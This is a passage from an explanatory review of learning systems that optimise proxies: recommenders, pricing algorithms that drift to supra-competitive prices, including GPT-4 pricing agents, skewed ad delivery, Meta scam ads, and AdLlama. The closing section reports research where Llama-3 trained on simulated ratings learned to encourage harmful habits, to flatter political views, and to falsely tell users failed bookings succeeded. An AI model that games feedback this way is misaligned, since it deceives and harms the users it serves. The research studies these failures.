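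The method also needs a formula for how tastes turn into choices. The researchers deliberately chose a setting that rewarded manipulation. What counts as a natural change in tastes is also open to dispute, because a random feed reflects whatever is in the catalogue, which on some sites is mostly junk. Like any score based on a person's original tastes, the penalty also applies to welcome changes, such as a listener discovering jazz.

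### Whether real people change this way

In each simulation, the researchers assumed how recommendations change people and then found that a recommender changed them. This is a sound way to learn what an algorithm would do if people responded as assumed, but it provides no evidence that they do. None of the field experiments found anything like interests that grow without limit.

A narrowing feed does not prove that a user's tastes have narrowed. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) gives the example of two film fans, one who likes drama and horror and one who likes drama and science fiction. If the system first recommends a drama to both, both rate it highly, so it recommends more dramas and never collects the ratings that would show how their tastes differ. Their recommendations become identical even though their tastes haven't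 changed. An engineer can fix this feedback loop by correcting the data for the fact that the system chose which films people rated. That correction would not bring back the fans' old tastes if they had really lost interest in everything but drama.

Some studies also find that people's own choices matter more than the ranking, which would mean that a recommender mostly serves demand that already exists. Jiang and colleagues cite 2015 research on Facebook, which found that users' choices about what to click limited their exposure to opposing views more than the algorithm did. Milli and colleagues note that studies of "rabbit holes" on YouTube found that people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites.

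But earlier rankings may have shaped a person's choices, and the experiment on X provides the best evidence of this. Among users who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one became 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points more likely to have a negative view of Ukraine's president. They were also more likely to follow conservative accounts (11.7% did, against 8.0% of those who did not switch). When users of the ranked feed switched to the chronological one, however, their views did not move back.

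Gauthier and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed introduces users to political activists, some users follow them, and those accounts then appear in the chronological feed too. This may also be why the Meta experiments found no effect from switching off the ranking, since most participants had already used it for years. A study that counts follows and subscriptions as the user's own choice would miss the ranking's influence on them.

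The shift in opinion was modest, at 0.12 SD on an overall index of political attitudes, and may have had little to do with learning from clicks. The ranked feed promoted conservative posts and demoted traditional media, but the experiment does not show whether this was due to engagement, the mix of people who post on X or some decision by the company. Like the Meta trials, it compared a ranked feed with an unranked one. Isolating the effect of continual learning would require comparing a ranking that keeps updating with a frozen copy, preferably for a year or more. A platform could do this with a long-term holdout group, but outsiders with a browser extension could not.

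If Gauthier and colleagues are right about the mechanism, a company that went back to an older ranking would still have the follow lists that the bad ranking produced, and the older ranking would use them as evidence of what users want.

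## Pricing algorithms: can learners raise prices without being told to?

A recommender learns from users whom its own earlier choices may have changed. With pricing algorithms, a shop's sales also depend on what its competitors charge, and the competitors' algorithms may be learning at the same time. The reward is usually profit, which is close to what the seller wants but leaves out the buyers, who may be harmed.

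Competitors who agree to keep prices high generally break the law. In simulations, separate learning algorithms can reach the same prices without any agreement or instruction to cooperate. Evidence from real markets is more limited, though the study of German petrol stations is credible.

### How a bandit sets prices

A bandit can set prices the same way it chose between the shop's two sales messages, with each price as an option and the resulting profit as the reward. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) cites research in which such algorithms substantially raised sellers' profits. They work best for a seller without competitors. Sellers with competitors often use them too, and the algorithm then treats the effect of a rival's price change as random variation in demand.

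Suppose two sellers of similar products can each charge $4 or $6 and have no costs. The table shows what one of them earns per day.

| | Rival charges $4 | Rival charges $6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller charges $4** | $40 (10 sales) | $56 (14 sales) |
| **Seller charges $6** | $24 (4 sales) | $48 (8 sales) |

A seller earns more that day by charging $4, whatever the rival does. If both sellers charge $4, neither can gain by changing its own price alone. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, and they call prices above this level supra-competitive. Both sellers would be better off if both charged $6.

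Each algorithm receives data only on its own prices and profits. If the sellers test both prices equally often and independently, each faces a rival charging $4 half the time. Average profit is then (24 + 48) / 2 = $36 at the $6 price and (40 + 56) / 2 = $48 at the $4 price, so both settle on $4. If they happen to test the same price at the same time, each earns $48 at the $6 price and $40 at the $4 price, so both settle on $6.

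If the two prices match on a share *c* of the days, the high price earns 24 + 24*c* on average and the low price earns 56 − 16*c*. The high price looks better once *c* exceeds 0.8, so the tests do not have to coincide perfectly.

The algorithms have calculated these averages correctly, but the averages understate how many customers a seller would lose by raising its price alone. When the sellers' price tests coincide, going from $4 to $6 appears to lose a seller two of its ten customers. It would lose six if its rival stayed at $4.

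### Why separate tests can coincide

Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, asked whether tests could come to coincide without any coordination. Their sellers use UCB, one of the bandits in the simulation of drifting interests. It gives each price a score,

average profit so far + √(2 ln *t* / *n*),

where *t* is the number of periods so far and *n* is how often the seller has tried that price. The seller always charges the price with the highest score. The second term grows slowly for a neglected price, so the algorithm retries it now and then. Apart from breaking ties, it does nothing at random.

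Suppose demand is steady, and that profits are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, as the formula normally requires. On the first day, one seller tries $4 and the other $6, and on the second day they swap. Each has now earned $56 at the low price and $24 at the high one. Their records are identical, so they make the same choice every day from the third day on. At first both charge $4, but each earns only $40 because the other is charging the same price, so the average for $4 falls. When they retry $6, again together, each earns $48 and the average for $6 rises. Eventually $6 looks better to both. They occasionally test $4 again on the same day, earn $40 each and return to $6.

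Hansen and colleagues prove that whenever two UCB sellers choose between two prices with this structure and demand has no noise, their prices match from the third period on and the share of periods at the low price shrinks towards zero.

Real demand varies by chance, so the sellers see different results and become less likely to test the same prices at the same time. To see how much variation this takes, the researchers simulated sellers choosing among 91 prices over two million periods. The competitive price was $0.40, and a single owner of both products would have charged $0.80. The sellers ended up at about $0.40 when demand was very noisy and about $0.80 when it was very steady. Their prices were within a cent of each other in 69% of the simulations with very steady demand, compared with 3% with very noisy demand. Prices were highest when both sellers had clean data, which would normally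 be expected to help a seller learn better.

In these simulations, prices stayed competitive at every noise level when both sellers picked a random price 1% of the time and otherwise charged the best price so far. Random testing may not work in every setting. In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026), sellers test prices independently, estimate demand from the results and then charge whichever price looks best. Their prices become correlated in this later stage and rise anyway. The same paper cites a proof that some other bandits, including one called Exp3, reach competitive prices.

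Hansen and colleagues also looked for the pattern in records of 830 Amazon products. The prices of the top two sellers tended to be either almost unrelated or almost perfectly correlated, as in the simulations. Where demand seemed steadiest, judging by the flow of new reviews, those two sellers also charged more relative to others. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers could not observe the sellers' algorithms, sales or costs.

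### Sellers that learned to punish price cuts

Each of Hansen's sellers would earn more by undercutting the other, but neither can learn this from its data. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) also found high prices, but a seller there could not profit by undercutting them.

The two sellers use Q-learning. Each chooses among 15 prices and learns a separate value for each price given the pair of prices charged in the previous period. There are 225 possible pairs, so each seller has 3,375 values to learn. Both start by choosing prices at random and do so less often over time. A run ends once neither seller has changed its strategy for 100,000 periods, and the researchers did 1,000 runs for each combination of settings.

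The sellers earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. To find out what kept prices up, the researchers forced one seller to cut its price for a single period. The other seller then cut its price too, and over the next five to seven periods both usually returned to the old price. The forced cut lost money overall in more than 95% of cases.

The two-seller example shows why. A seller who drops to $4 while the rival stays at $6 earns $56 that day instead of $48, a gain of $8. If the rival then drops to $4 as well, each seller earns $40 a day, $8 less than when both charged $6. One day of this price war cancels the first seller's gain, and a second leaves that seller worse off than if it had stayed at $6.

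This strategy depends on memory and on giving weight to future profits. Calvano's sellers priced almost competitively when they had no memory of past prices, and earned little extra when they gave future profits little weight. A reward with a short horizon would therefore prevent this kind of collusion but would not help with Hansen's sellers, which reach high prices without remembering what their rivals did.

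Many economists, including Calvano and colleagues, reserve the word "collusion" for high prices sustained by rewards and punishments. Other work, such as *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), uses it for any supra-competitive outcome of learning algorithms. Buyers pay the same either way, but the distinction matters to regulators deciding what to look for.

Another of Calvano's experiments is directly relevant to whether agents should keep learning after release. The researchers paired sellers that had finished learning with new rivals. The extra profit fell from 85% of the monopoly gain to about 20%, because each original pair had learned its own way of coordinating. The sellers then adapted, and profits recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time. A tester who tried such an algorithm against an unfamiliar rival before release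 would probably have seen fairly low prices and approved it, and prices would have risen later as the algorithm learned in the market.

### German petrol stations

Pricing software with machine learning became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Stations must report every price change to the authorities, so researchers have a complete record of prices, but nobody publishes a list of which stations use the software. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) inferred adoption from three measures: how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how fast it reacted to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed abruptly within four weeks. They classified about 30% of stations as adopters, most of them from the middle of 2017.

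Stations that buy such software may differ from others, for instance by having better managers. To account for this, the researchers predicted whether each station would adopt the software from the share of its brand's stations that had done so. A brand's head office may push its stations to adopt, but its decision should have little to do with conditions at any one station.

In places with two stations, margins were about 38% (3.2 cents per litre) higher where both had adopted the software than where neither had. Margins did not change where only one had adopted it, and did not change significantly at stations with no competitor in their postcode. If the software had raised margins just by predicting demand better, margins at stations without competitors should have risen too, so it more likely weakened competition. The published version (2024) extends the result to places with three stations,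 where margins rose only if all three adopted the software.

The increase began about a year after all the local stations had adopted the software, which fits the idea that it needed time to learn. These stations also became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow a rise. This resembles the punishment in Calvano's simulations. However, Assad and colleagues used quick reactions as one sign that a station had adopted the software, so part of the finding may result from their method. The different responses to cuts and rises are harder to explain by the method alone.

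The estimates depend on how researchers identify adopters. Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, summarise a later version of the study that uses four signs of adoption and finds that only about 20% of stations adopted. Margins rose by an average of 15% in that version, compared with 9% in the earlier one, but the rise in places where every station adopted stayed close to 40%.

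The study cannot show what the software did. Harrington (2024) writes that many German stations adopted a product from one company, a2i Systems. If neighbouring stations shared a supplier, its system might have coordinated their prices directly, which would be a different problem from separate algorithms learning to coordinate. Clark and Ershov recommend that regulators find out who uses which product.

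### Language models that set prices

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) report in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that companies, including several airlines, have started to use language models for pricing. Their experiment put two sellers, each run by GPT-4, in the same simulated market that Calvano and colleagues used. In each of 300 periods, a model received the recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written in the previous period. The researchers prompted the models without changing their weights, so anything a model learned was in its context and notes, at levels CL1 and CL2 in the terms of Pacchiardi and colleagues.

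The prompt asked for the highest long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. Prices still rose above the competitive level within 300 periods. One version of the prompt added that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Another repeated that the model should not undermine profitability, and it led to much higher prices, with total profits close to a monopoly's. A shop owner could easily write either version without thinking about competition. GPT-5.2, a later model, also reached prices above the competitive level.

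When the models mentioned price wars in their notes, it was nearly always as something to avoid. To check whether the notes affected prices, the researchers rewound the simulation and replaced a model's notes with a single sentence, such as advice to "avoid constantly undercutting the competitor prices to protect profit margins". The model then charged substantially more. A manager who checked the notes would probably read that sentence as ordinary business advice.

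### Doubts about the simulations

Calvano's sellers learn very slowly, needing about 850,000 periods to settle down with typical settings. At one price change every five minutes, that would take around eight years, in which costs, products and competitors would all change. Calvano and colleagues reply that prices start to rise long before that point, and that companies can do some of the training in simulation. But when a competitor entered and left the market at random, the extra profit fell below 60% of the monopoly gain, and punishments became too mild to deter many price cuts. Having more competitors also reduced the extra profit, to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

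*Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) points out that most of these experiments use Q-learning, although there is little evidence that companies use it widely for pricing. Small technical choices also affect the results. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes work in which prices rose because each algorithm updated its estimate only for the price it had just charged.

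The language-model experiments avoid the problem of slow learning, but they too use a simple market. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes that such studies usually pair identical or nearly identical agents, while real companies use different models, prompts and update schedules. Fish and colleagues report that their result held with some differences between the sellers, though no study could test every combination.

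Pricing algorithms can also help buyers. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, summarises evidence that landlords who use them cut rents faster in a downturn. Cartel members with better forecasts may also be tempted to undercut each other when they expect high demand.

Hansen's sellers are making a mistake, but it seems too optimistic to expect companies to replace the software soon because of it. Each seller in the example earns $48 a day, and its owner would compare that with the $40 it earned before. The owner would be unlikely to replace the software for failing to earn $56, because that figure appears nowhere in the records.

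### Price tests on shoppers

Online sellers can also show different shoppers different prices at the same time, which the sellers discussed so far did not do. In December 2025, Consumer Reports and the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative reported on a check in which 437 volunteers looked up the same groceries on the delivery service Instacart. About three quarters of the items had more than one price, and an item's highest price was up to 23% above its lowest. Instacart said its price tests were random and did not use personal data. It ended them later that month.

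A random test of this kind is an A/B test on prices. Personalised pricing goes further by predicting what each shopper will pay. Its effect on shoppers is uncertain. Assad and colleagues cite experiments in which personalised prices raised profits while most customers also benefited, presumably because many of them got a discount. The remaining customers paid more, and a company that looked only at average revenue would not see who they were.

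In the two-seller example, testing both prices at the same time would protect against the mistake that Hansen's sellers make. If a seller shows $4 to half its visitors and $6 to the other half on the same day, both groups can see the same rival price, so the lower price earns more whatever the rival charges. Shoppers understandably dislike finding out that a neighbour paid less, so changing the price for everybody from one day to the next seems fairer, but that lets the rival's price changes distort the comparison.

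### What the law covers

Competition law mostly targets agreements. Clark and Ershov wrote in 2023 that a company that adopts pricing software on its own would not break the competition laws of most jurisdictions, even if prices rose as a result. Courts look for communication between competitors, and the sellers in these simulations never communicate.

Pricing software that competitors share is easier to challenge. In 2022 and 2023, tenants in the United States filed more than 20 lawsuits accusing RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, of helping landlords coordinate. California's AB 325, in effect since January 2026, bans using a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement that restrains trade. The law defines such an algorithm as one that two or more businesses use and that relies on competitors' data. This definition would not cover Hansen's sellers, since each runs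 its own algorithm and uses no data about the other.

For the same reason, Hansen's sellers would escape the ban that the economists Brown and MacKay have proposed on algorithms that respond to rivals' prices. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities obtain suspicious algorithms and test them in a simulated market to see whether they punish price cuts. This might catch Calvano's sellers if the test lasts long enough for them to learn to coordinate, but it would miss Hansen's, which don't punish price cuts.

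Rules on personalised prices mainly require disclosure. Since November 2025, New York has required most sellers that set prices with an algorithm and a customer's personal data to say so next to the price. The EU has had a similar rule for online sales since 2022. Neither rule seems to cover purely random price tests like those Instacart described.

American officials expect companies to understand their own software. Fish and colleagues quote a 2026 speech in which Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department said that "'The model did it' is not compliance". A company might struggle to meet that standard because its data may look entirely normal.

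### Why the seller's own figures look healthy

When both sellers in the example move from $4 to $6, each one's dashboard shows daily profit rising from $40 to $48. Sales fall from ten to eight, as expected after a price increase. Refunds and complaints may not change, so a guardrail metric on either would not raise an alarm, and an engineer would have no obvious reason to roll the algorithm back.

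The harm is visible only in totals for the whole market, where buyers used to get 20 items for $80 and now get 16 for $96. To detect this in Germany, researchers needed the prices of every petrol station in the country and a comparison between places where all, some or none of the stations had adopted the software. Few other markets have such records. Publishing them also has a drawback, as Clark and Ershov point out, because pricing algorithms can use the same data to track rivals' prices and react within minutes.

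A single seller can still check for part of the problem by recording competitors' public prices during its own tests and seeing whether they moved at the same time. If they did, its estimate of how customers respond to price is unreliable, and it should repeat the test at random times or on randomly chosen shoppers. The seller has little commercial reason to check while profits are rising, and checking would not reveal a rival that has learned to punish price cuts. Detecting such a rival would require a regulator, or a marketplace that can see both sellers.

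## Advertising systems: what automatic optimisation selects for

An advertiser on a large platform usually lets the platform's software decide who sees the ad and how much to bid for each viewer. The software may also suggest the ad's wording, whereas pricing software leaves the seller to decide what to offer and how to describe it. Advertising software learns from clicks and sales, and often finds customers the advertiser would have missed. But it can also show a job ad almost entirely to men, or show more scam ads to people who have already clicked on one.

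### How an ad finds its audience

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, describe the process on Facebook. The advertiser supplies text and an image, chooses which users may see the ad, sets a budget and picks a goal, such as views, clicks or sales. Facebook then bids on the advertiser's behalf. Whenever it has space to show a user an ad, it holds an auction among the ads aimed at that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that ranks them:

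total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this user will take the action the advertiser wants, such as clicking the ad. Meta's machine learning controls all three numbers, and advertisers cannot see them. Each ad's results then become data for later predictions.

An ad that bids $1 per click might have a predicted click rate of 2.0% in one group of users and 2.4% in another. Leaving the quality score aside, each showing is worth 2.0 cents in the first group and 2.4 cents in the second. If the best competing ad is worth 2.2 cents in both groups, this ad wins every auction in the second group and none in the first, so its whole budget goes to the second group.

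If the predictions are right, the advertiser benefits. A budget that pays for 10,000 showings brings 240 clicks this way, against 220 with an even split. Small shops probably gain the most, because they can't afford to research who buys their products. Users also see more ads that interest them.

But the gap may be due to chance. After 1,000 showings in each group, it is 24 clicks against 20, and more than half the time, two groups with the same true click rate would differ by at least 4 clicks. Once the second group gets the whole budget, the platform collects no new clicks from the first group to correct the estimate. Real ad delivery is less extreme because competing bids vary from user to user and platforms limit how often one person sees the same advertiser's ads.

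Bidding systems also optimise for the exact goal the advertiser sets. Google lets advertisers set a target, such as an average cost per sale. According to Google's *Changes to target based bid strategies*, campaigns that had been beating their targets would move closer to them after 17 August 2026. A shop that had set a target of $50 per sale but was paying $30 could therefore pay more for each sale, perhaps in return for more sales, unless it lowered the target.

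### Skewed delivery of job and housing ads

Ali and colleagues tested whether Facebook's ad delivery favours some groups even when the advertiser excludes nobody. They spent over $8,500 on hundreds of ads, changing one feature at a time and keeping the target audience the same. Facebook reports the sex of an ad's viewers but not their race, so the researchers used North Carolina's voter records to build audiences in which white voters lived in one set of regions and Black voters in another. They could then infer the racial mix of an ad's viewers from Facebook's regional figures.

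The job ads all had the same targeting and were optimised for clicks. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber job ads, 85% female for supermarket cashier job ads, and 75% Black for taxi job ads. Audiences for the housing ads ranged from about 51% to 72% Black. The researchers ran these ads themselves, so the results show that large skews can happen, but not how common they are.

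To test whether viewers' reactions caused the skew, the researchers made stereotypically male and female images 98% transparent. People saw a blank white square, but software could still read the picture. The ads still reached significantly different audiences. Viewers could not have reacted to a difference they couldn't see, so Facebook must have predicted from the image who would be interested, presumably using what it had learned from other ads. Deleting everything the platform had learned from one employer's ad would therefore not remove the skew.

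A group can also miss out on an ad that it likes. Ali and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Lambrecht and Tucker, in which an ad promoting science and technology reached more men than women, although women were more likely to click on it. According to Lambrecht and Tucker, this happened because women's higher click rates made them more expensive to reach. If 1,000 showings cost $15 for women and $10 for men, with click rates of 2.4% and 2.0%, a click costs about 63 cents from a woman and 50 cents from a man. Software that optimises for the cheapest clicks will then show the ad to men, even if all its predictions are correct.

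Ali and colleagues tested the price explanation by running the same ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55% of the audience at very low budgets and under 45% at high ones. This fits the explanation that small bidders lose the auctions for users who are more expensive to reach. An employer with a small budget may therefore reach fewer women without choosing to.

### The Meta settlement

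In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta over its housing ads and settled the case at the same time. The complaint, summarised in the department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex to decide who saw the ads. In the department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $115,054, then the maximum penalty, and to build the Variance Reduction System. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) announced the system's launch for housing ads and a plan to extend it to job and credit ads.

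The system compares each group's share of all the ads shown to the housing ad's potential audience in the last 30 days with that group's share of the housing ad's own showings. The variance is half the sum of the absolute differences between these shares. If men and women each saw 50% of the ads shown to the potential audience, but the housing ad's showings go 40% to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10), or 10%.

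While the ad runs, the system repeatedly measures the variance and raises or lowers the bid for particular users to reduce it. Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes, but the software that adjusts the bids does not receive any individual's race or sex. For housing ads shown at least 1,000 times, Meta had to keep the variance by sex within 10% in 91.7% of ads, and the variance by race within 10% in 81%. Guidehouse, the outside reviewer that Meta proposed and paid, verified that Meta met its targets from May to August 2024.

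Imana and colleagues tested the system without Meta's help. They ran pairs of ads for products such as hair care, golf and university courses, and declared one ad in each pair as a housing ad to switch the system on. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. Variance by sex was already below 5% without the system in 15 of 18 pairs.

The system therefore did what the settlement required, but across all 36 pairs it reduced the number of people an ad reached by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching them by 12%. Advertisers paid the extra cost without being told. In four of six tests with the hair-care ad, both groups being compared saw less of it. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, calls this "leveling down" and objects that it benefits no group. It can be avoided, since Imana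 and colleagues report that splitting an ad's budget between groups reached more people in every group, at a lower cost, than Meta's system did.

The settlement's measure was also an imperfect proxy. It counts showings instead of people, so an ad that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero. It also gives every ad equal weight, however large. Using political ads as a stand-in, Imana and colleagues calculate that Meta could have met the race target while leaving out the largest 19% of ads, which account for about 79% of showings, though they do not claim that Meta did this.

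Enforcement seems to have made the system more effective. The hair-care ad's audience was 60–65% Black without the system and about 43–44% Black when the researchers declared it as a housing ad. When they declared it as a job or credit ad, for which Meta used the system voluntarily, the share was 55–60%. The researchers made this comparison with only one ad, though they repeated it with three audiences.

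In January 2023 the Justice Department said that court oversight would run until 27 June 2026. After that date, the settlement no longer obliges Meta to use the system. Meta still had special categories for such ads on 30 August, according to a copy of its help page recorded that day by ConductAtlas (2026). Meta's *Special Ad Categories* requires US advertisers to declare ads for financial products. Declaring a category used to switch the system on, but the requirement does not show that Meta still adjusts the bids.

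### More scams for people who click on scams

To an advertising system, a click on a fake investment scheme looks like interest in investments. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints a November 2025 Reuters report based on internal Meta documents. According to these documents, Meta's system personalises ads by interest, so anyone who clicks on a scam ad will probably be shown more of them. The people most at risk are therefore likely to get the most scams. According to one document from December 2024, Meta's platforms showed an estimated 15 billion ads with clear signs of fraud every day.

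According to the documents, Meta bans an advertiser only if its software estimates at least a 95% chance of fraud. Suspected advertisers below that threshold have to pay more to win an auction. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said tests after this change showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue.

Such a penalty may protect vulnerable users least. Suppose it cuts the value of a suspected scammer's bid by 40%, and a scammer and an honest advertiser each bid $1 per click. For a typical user, with predicted click rates of 3% for the scam ad and 2% for the honest ad, the penalty reduces the scam ad's value from 3 cents to 1.8 cents, and the honest ad wins at 2 cents. For someone who has clicked on scams before, the predicted click rate for the scam ad might be 5%. Its value would then be 3 cents after the penalty, enough to beat the honest ad.

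A guardrail metric is one that must not get worse while a company optimises something else. Companies normally use these metrics to protect users or product quality, but the documents describe one that protected revenue. In the first half of 2025, the team vetting suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million. Stone told Reuters that this was not a hard limit. Meta had also estimated internally that scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of its 2024 revenue. Stone called this estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", and said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

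The fall in reports is encouraging, but users may also stop reporting if nothing happens when they do. According to a 2023 document, Meta had ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudsters' messages.

Whether platforms are liable for such ads is in dispute in American courts. MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal judge dismissed a case over fraudsters' ads. In another case, the Consumer Federation of America argued in July that Meta does not have sweeping immunity under Section 230, a law that protects platforms from liability for what others publish, according to MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026).

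### Fake conversions

An advertiser can avoid paying for idle clicks by asking the platform to look for conversions, meaning sales, sign-ups or other results the advertiser values. But bots, programs that pose as visitors, can fake some conversions too. Ad networks share revenue with the companies whose websites and apps carry the ads, so a dishonest owner can earn money by sending bots to click on the ads and fill in the forms they link to.

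An insurer might pay $1 per click and count each completed request for a quote as a conversion. If 2% of real visitors complete the form, each request costs $50. If bots on one website complete it 20% of the time, each request from that site costs $5. The bidding system will move the budget there, and the insurer's dashboard will show more requests at a lower cost. The next round of training data will contain more bots, so the system will get better at finding visitors that resemble them. Unlike bots that only click, bots that complete the form affect how the system spends the rest of the budget, as well as wasting money on their own clicks.

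The insurer will probably find out when its sales staff phone the applicants. It could then exclude the website, screen its feedback for signs of poisoning, or report only the requests that led to a policy, although these are rarer and arrive weeks later.

However, excluding a source of fake conversions may not stop all spending on it. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Meta tightens ad API rules, expands AI-driven targeting with new placement flexibility* describes an option that lets Meta spend up to 5% of a budget on placements the advertiser has excluded, if its system predicts better results there. Placements are where an ad can appear, such as the Facebook feed or partner apps. If fake conversions made a placement look successful, the system would predict good results there.

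### A/B tests with different audiences

Delivery can also distort the tests advertisers use to choose between ads. Even if a platform splits users between two ads at random, its software still selects which users in each group see the ad. In the experiments by Ali and colleagues, changing only an ad's image could change who saw it, so a test may be comparing different people as well as different ads.

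In this invented example, Ad 1 is 10% better with both age groups, but the platform mostly shows it to younger users, who click less on both ads.

| | Click rate, older users | Click rate, younger users | Share of showings to older users | Overall click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad 1 | 3.3% | 1.1% | 20% | 1.5% |
| Ad 2 | 3.0% | 1.0% | 80% | 2.6% |

An advertiser who looked only at the last column would drop the better ad. An automated system trained on the same column would make the same mistake across thousands of ads. Breaking the results down by age would solve the problem here, but the platform's predictions may depend on characteristics it doesn't report.

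### Ad text trained on clicks

Meta has extended this kind of optimisation to the words of the ad. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a language model that rewrites advertisers' text. The advertiser writes a first version, the model suggests alternatives, and the advertiser can edit them, ignore them or choose up to five versions to run.

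The researchers trained AdLlama in two steps. Advertisers had often tested several texts with the same image, title and targeting. From these records, the researchers made pairs of texts and marked the one with the higher click rate as better. A reward model learned from the pairs to score new text. It ranked similar texts better than one that they had trained to predict click rates directly. The language model then wrote ads and learned to increase

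score − β × distance from the earlier model − α × length of the text,

where β and α set the size of the two penalties. They added the length penalty because the model tended to write ads that were too long.

Ali and colleagues found that an ad's image strongly affected who saw it, so using the same image in both ads of a pair reduces the problem of different audiences. It may not remove the problem, because Facebook could still show the two texts to different people.

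Meta tested AdLlama for ten weeks in early 2024 on 34,849 American advertisers. It randomly gave each advertiser either AdLlama or an earlier model that imitated well-written ads. The click rate was about 3.3% with AdLlama and 3.1% with the earlier model, a relative increase of 6.7%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13%, so the true gain could be very small or about twice the estimate. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations of their ads, which suggests that they liked its text. Jiang and colleagues think such tools could help small businesses that lack marketing expertise.

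Assigning whole advertisers at random makes this a fairer comparison than a test between two ads. The comparison still doesn't show whether the new text persuaded the same people more often or reached people who click more. The researchers acknowledge that clicks are a proxy for sales, which are too rare to give a clear signal. They analysed clicks, views and the number of ads and variations, so the results don't show whether the text was accurate or whether customers were satisfied. An ad that overstates what a product does could score well, and experiments with simulated buyers have found that training a model to increase sales can make its pitches deceptive.

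AdLlama was trained offline, in a single round, on past ads. Jiang and colleagues suggest feeding the results of its own ads back into further rounds, so that it could follow new trends and try unfamiliar styles. Kuaishou's advertising model already learns continually, but it selects ads rather than writing them.

The Center for Digital Democracy, a campaign group, claims in *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (August 2026) that Meta has since gone further, and that Meta's systems now infer in real time what moves a young person and generate a message to match. This is a critic's description, not a measurement. If it is accurate, advertisers could hardly read every message before somebody saw it, whereas they could read AdLlama's suggestions first.

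## Experiments with simulated customers and users

AdLlama learned from the clicks of real Facebook users, and its reward did not measure whether the ads were true. To test whether such training makes language models deceptive, researchers have mostly used other language models to play shoppers, voters or patients. This avoids harming real people, and because the researchers know the truth about every product and booking, they can count the lies. But they also decide how the simulated people react, so a model trained on those reactions may learn behavior that real people would not have taught it.

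### Training on simulated ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model from Meta, on simulated ratings. The model had already had safety training and behaved well in almost all of the test conversations beforehand. One round of the new training ran as follows:

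1. The current model replies to simulated users, whose opening messages another language model wrote in advance.
2. A language model playing the user rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. Out of 160 conversations, that makes ten of each, and training ignores the other 140.
4. Training makes replies like the thumbs-up ones more likely and replies like the thumbs-down ones less likely.
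5. The updated model starts the next round.

The fourth step uses Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single replies marked good or bad. Many other methods need comparisons between two replies to the same message, which real users seldom provide. Each round uses new conversations with the latest model, so the data are on-policy, as at Cursor.

The researchers built four settings, each with a flaw in what earns a good rating.

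| Setting | What the simulated user does | What earns a good rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Describes a temptation, such as drinking or gambling again | Support for giving in | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | Asks for a flight, hotel, restaurant table or event ticket, but the booking tool fails | No mention of the failure | To hide the failure |
| Advice | Wonders whether to try something risky, such as smoking | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
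| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political view | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then got worse. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, more than three times the size of the Llama model.

### The booking that never happened

In the booking setting, the user cannot see the messages between the chatbot and the booking tool. A chatbot that admits the tool has failed tends to get a poor rating. When a booking failed, the trained model often told users that it had succeeded. Sometimes it acted as if it had not yet tried to book, for instance by asking for more details. At other times it questioned the trip, asking one user whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

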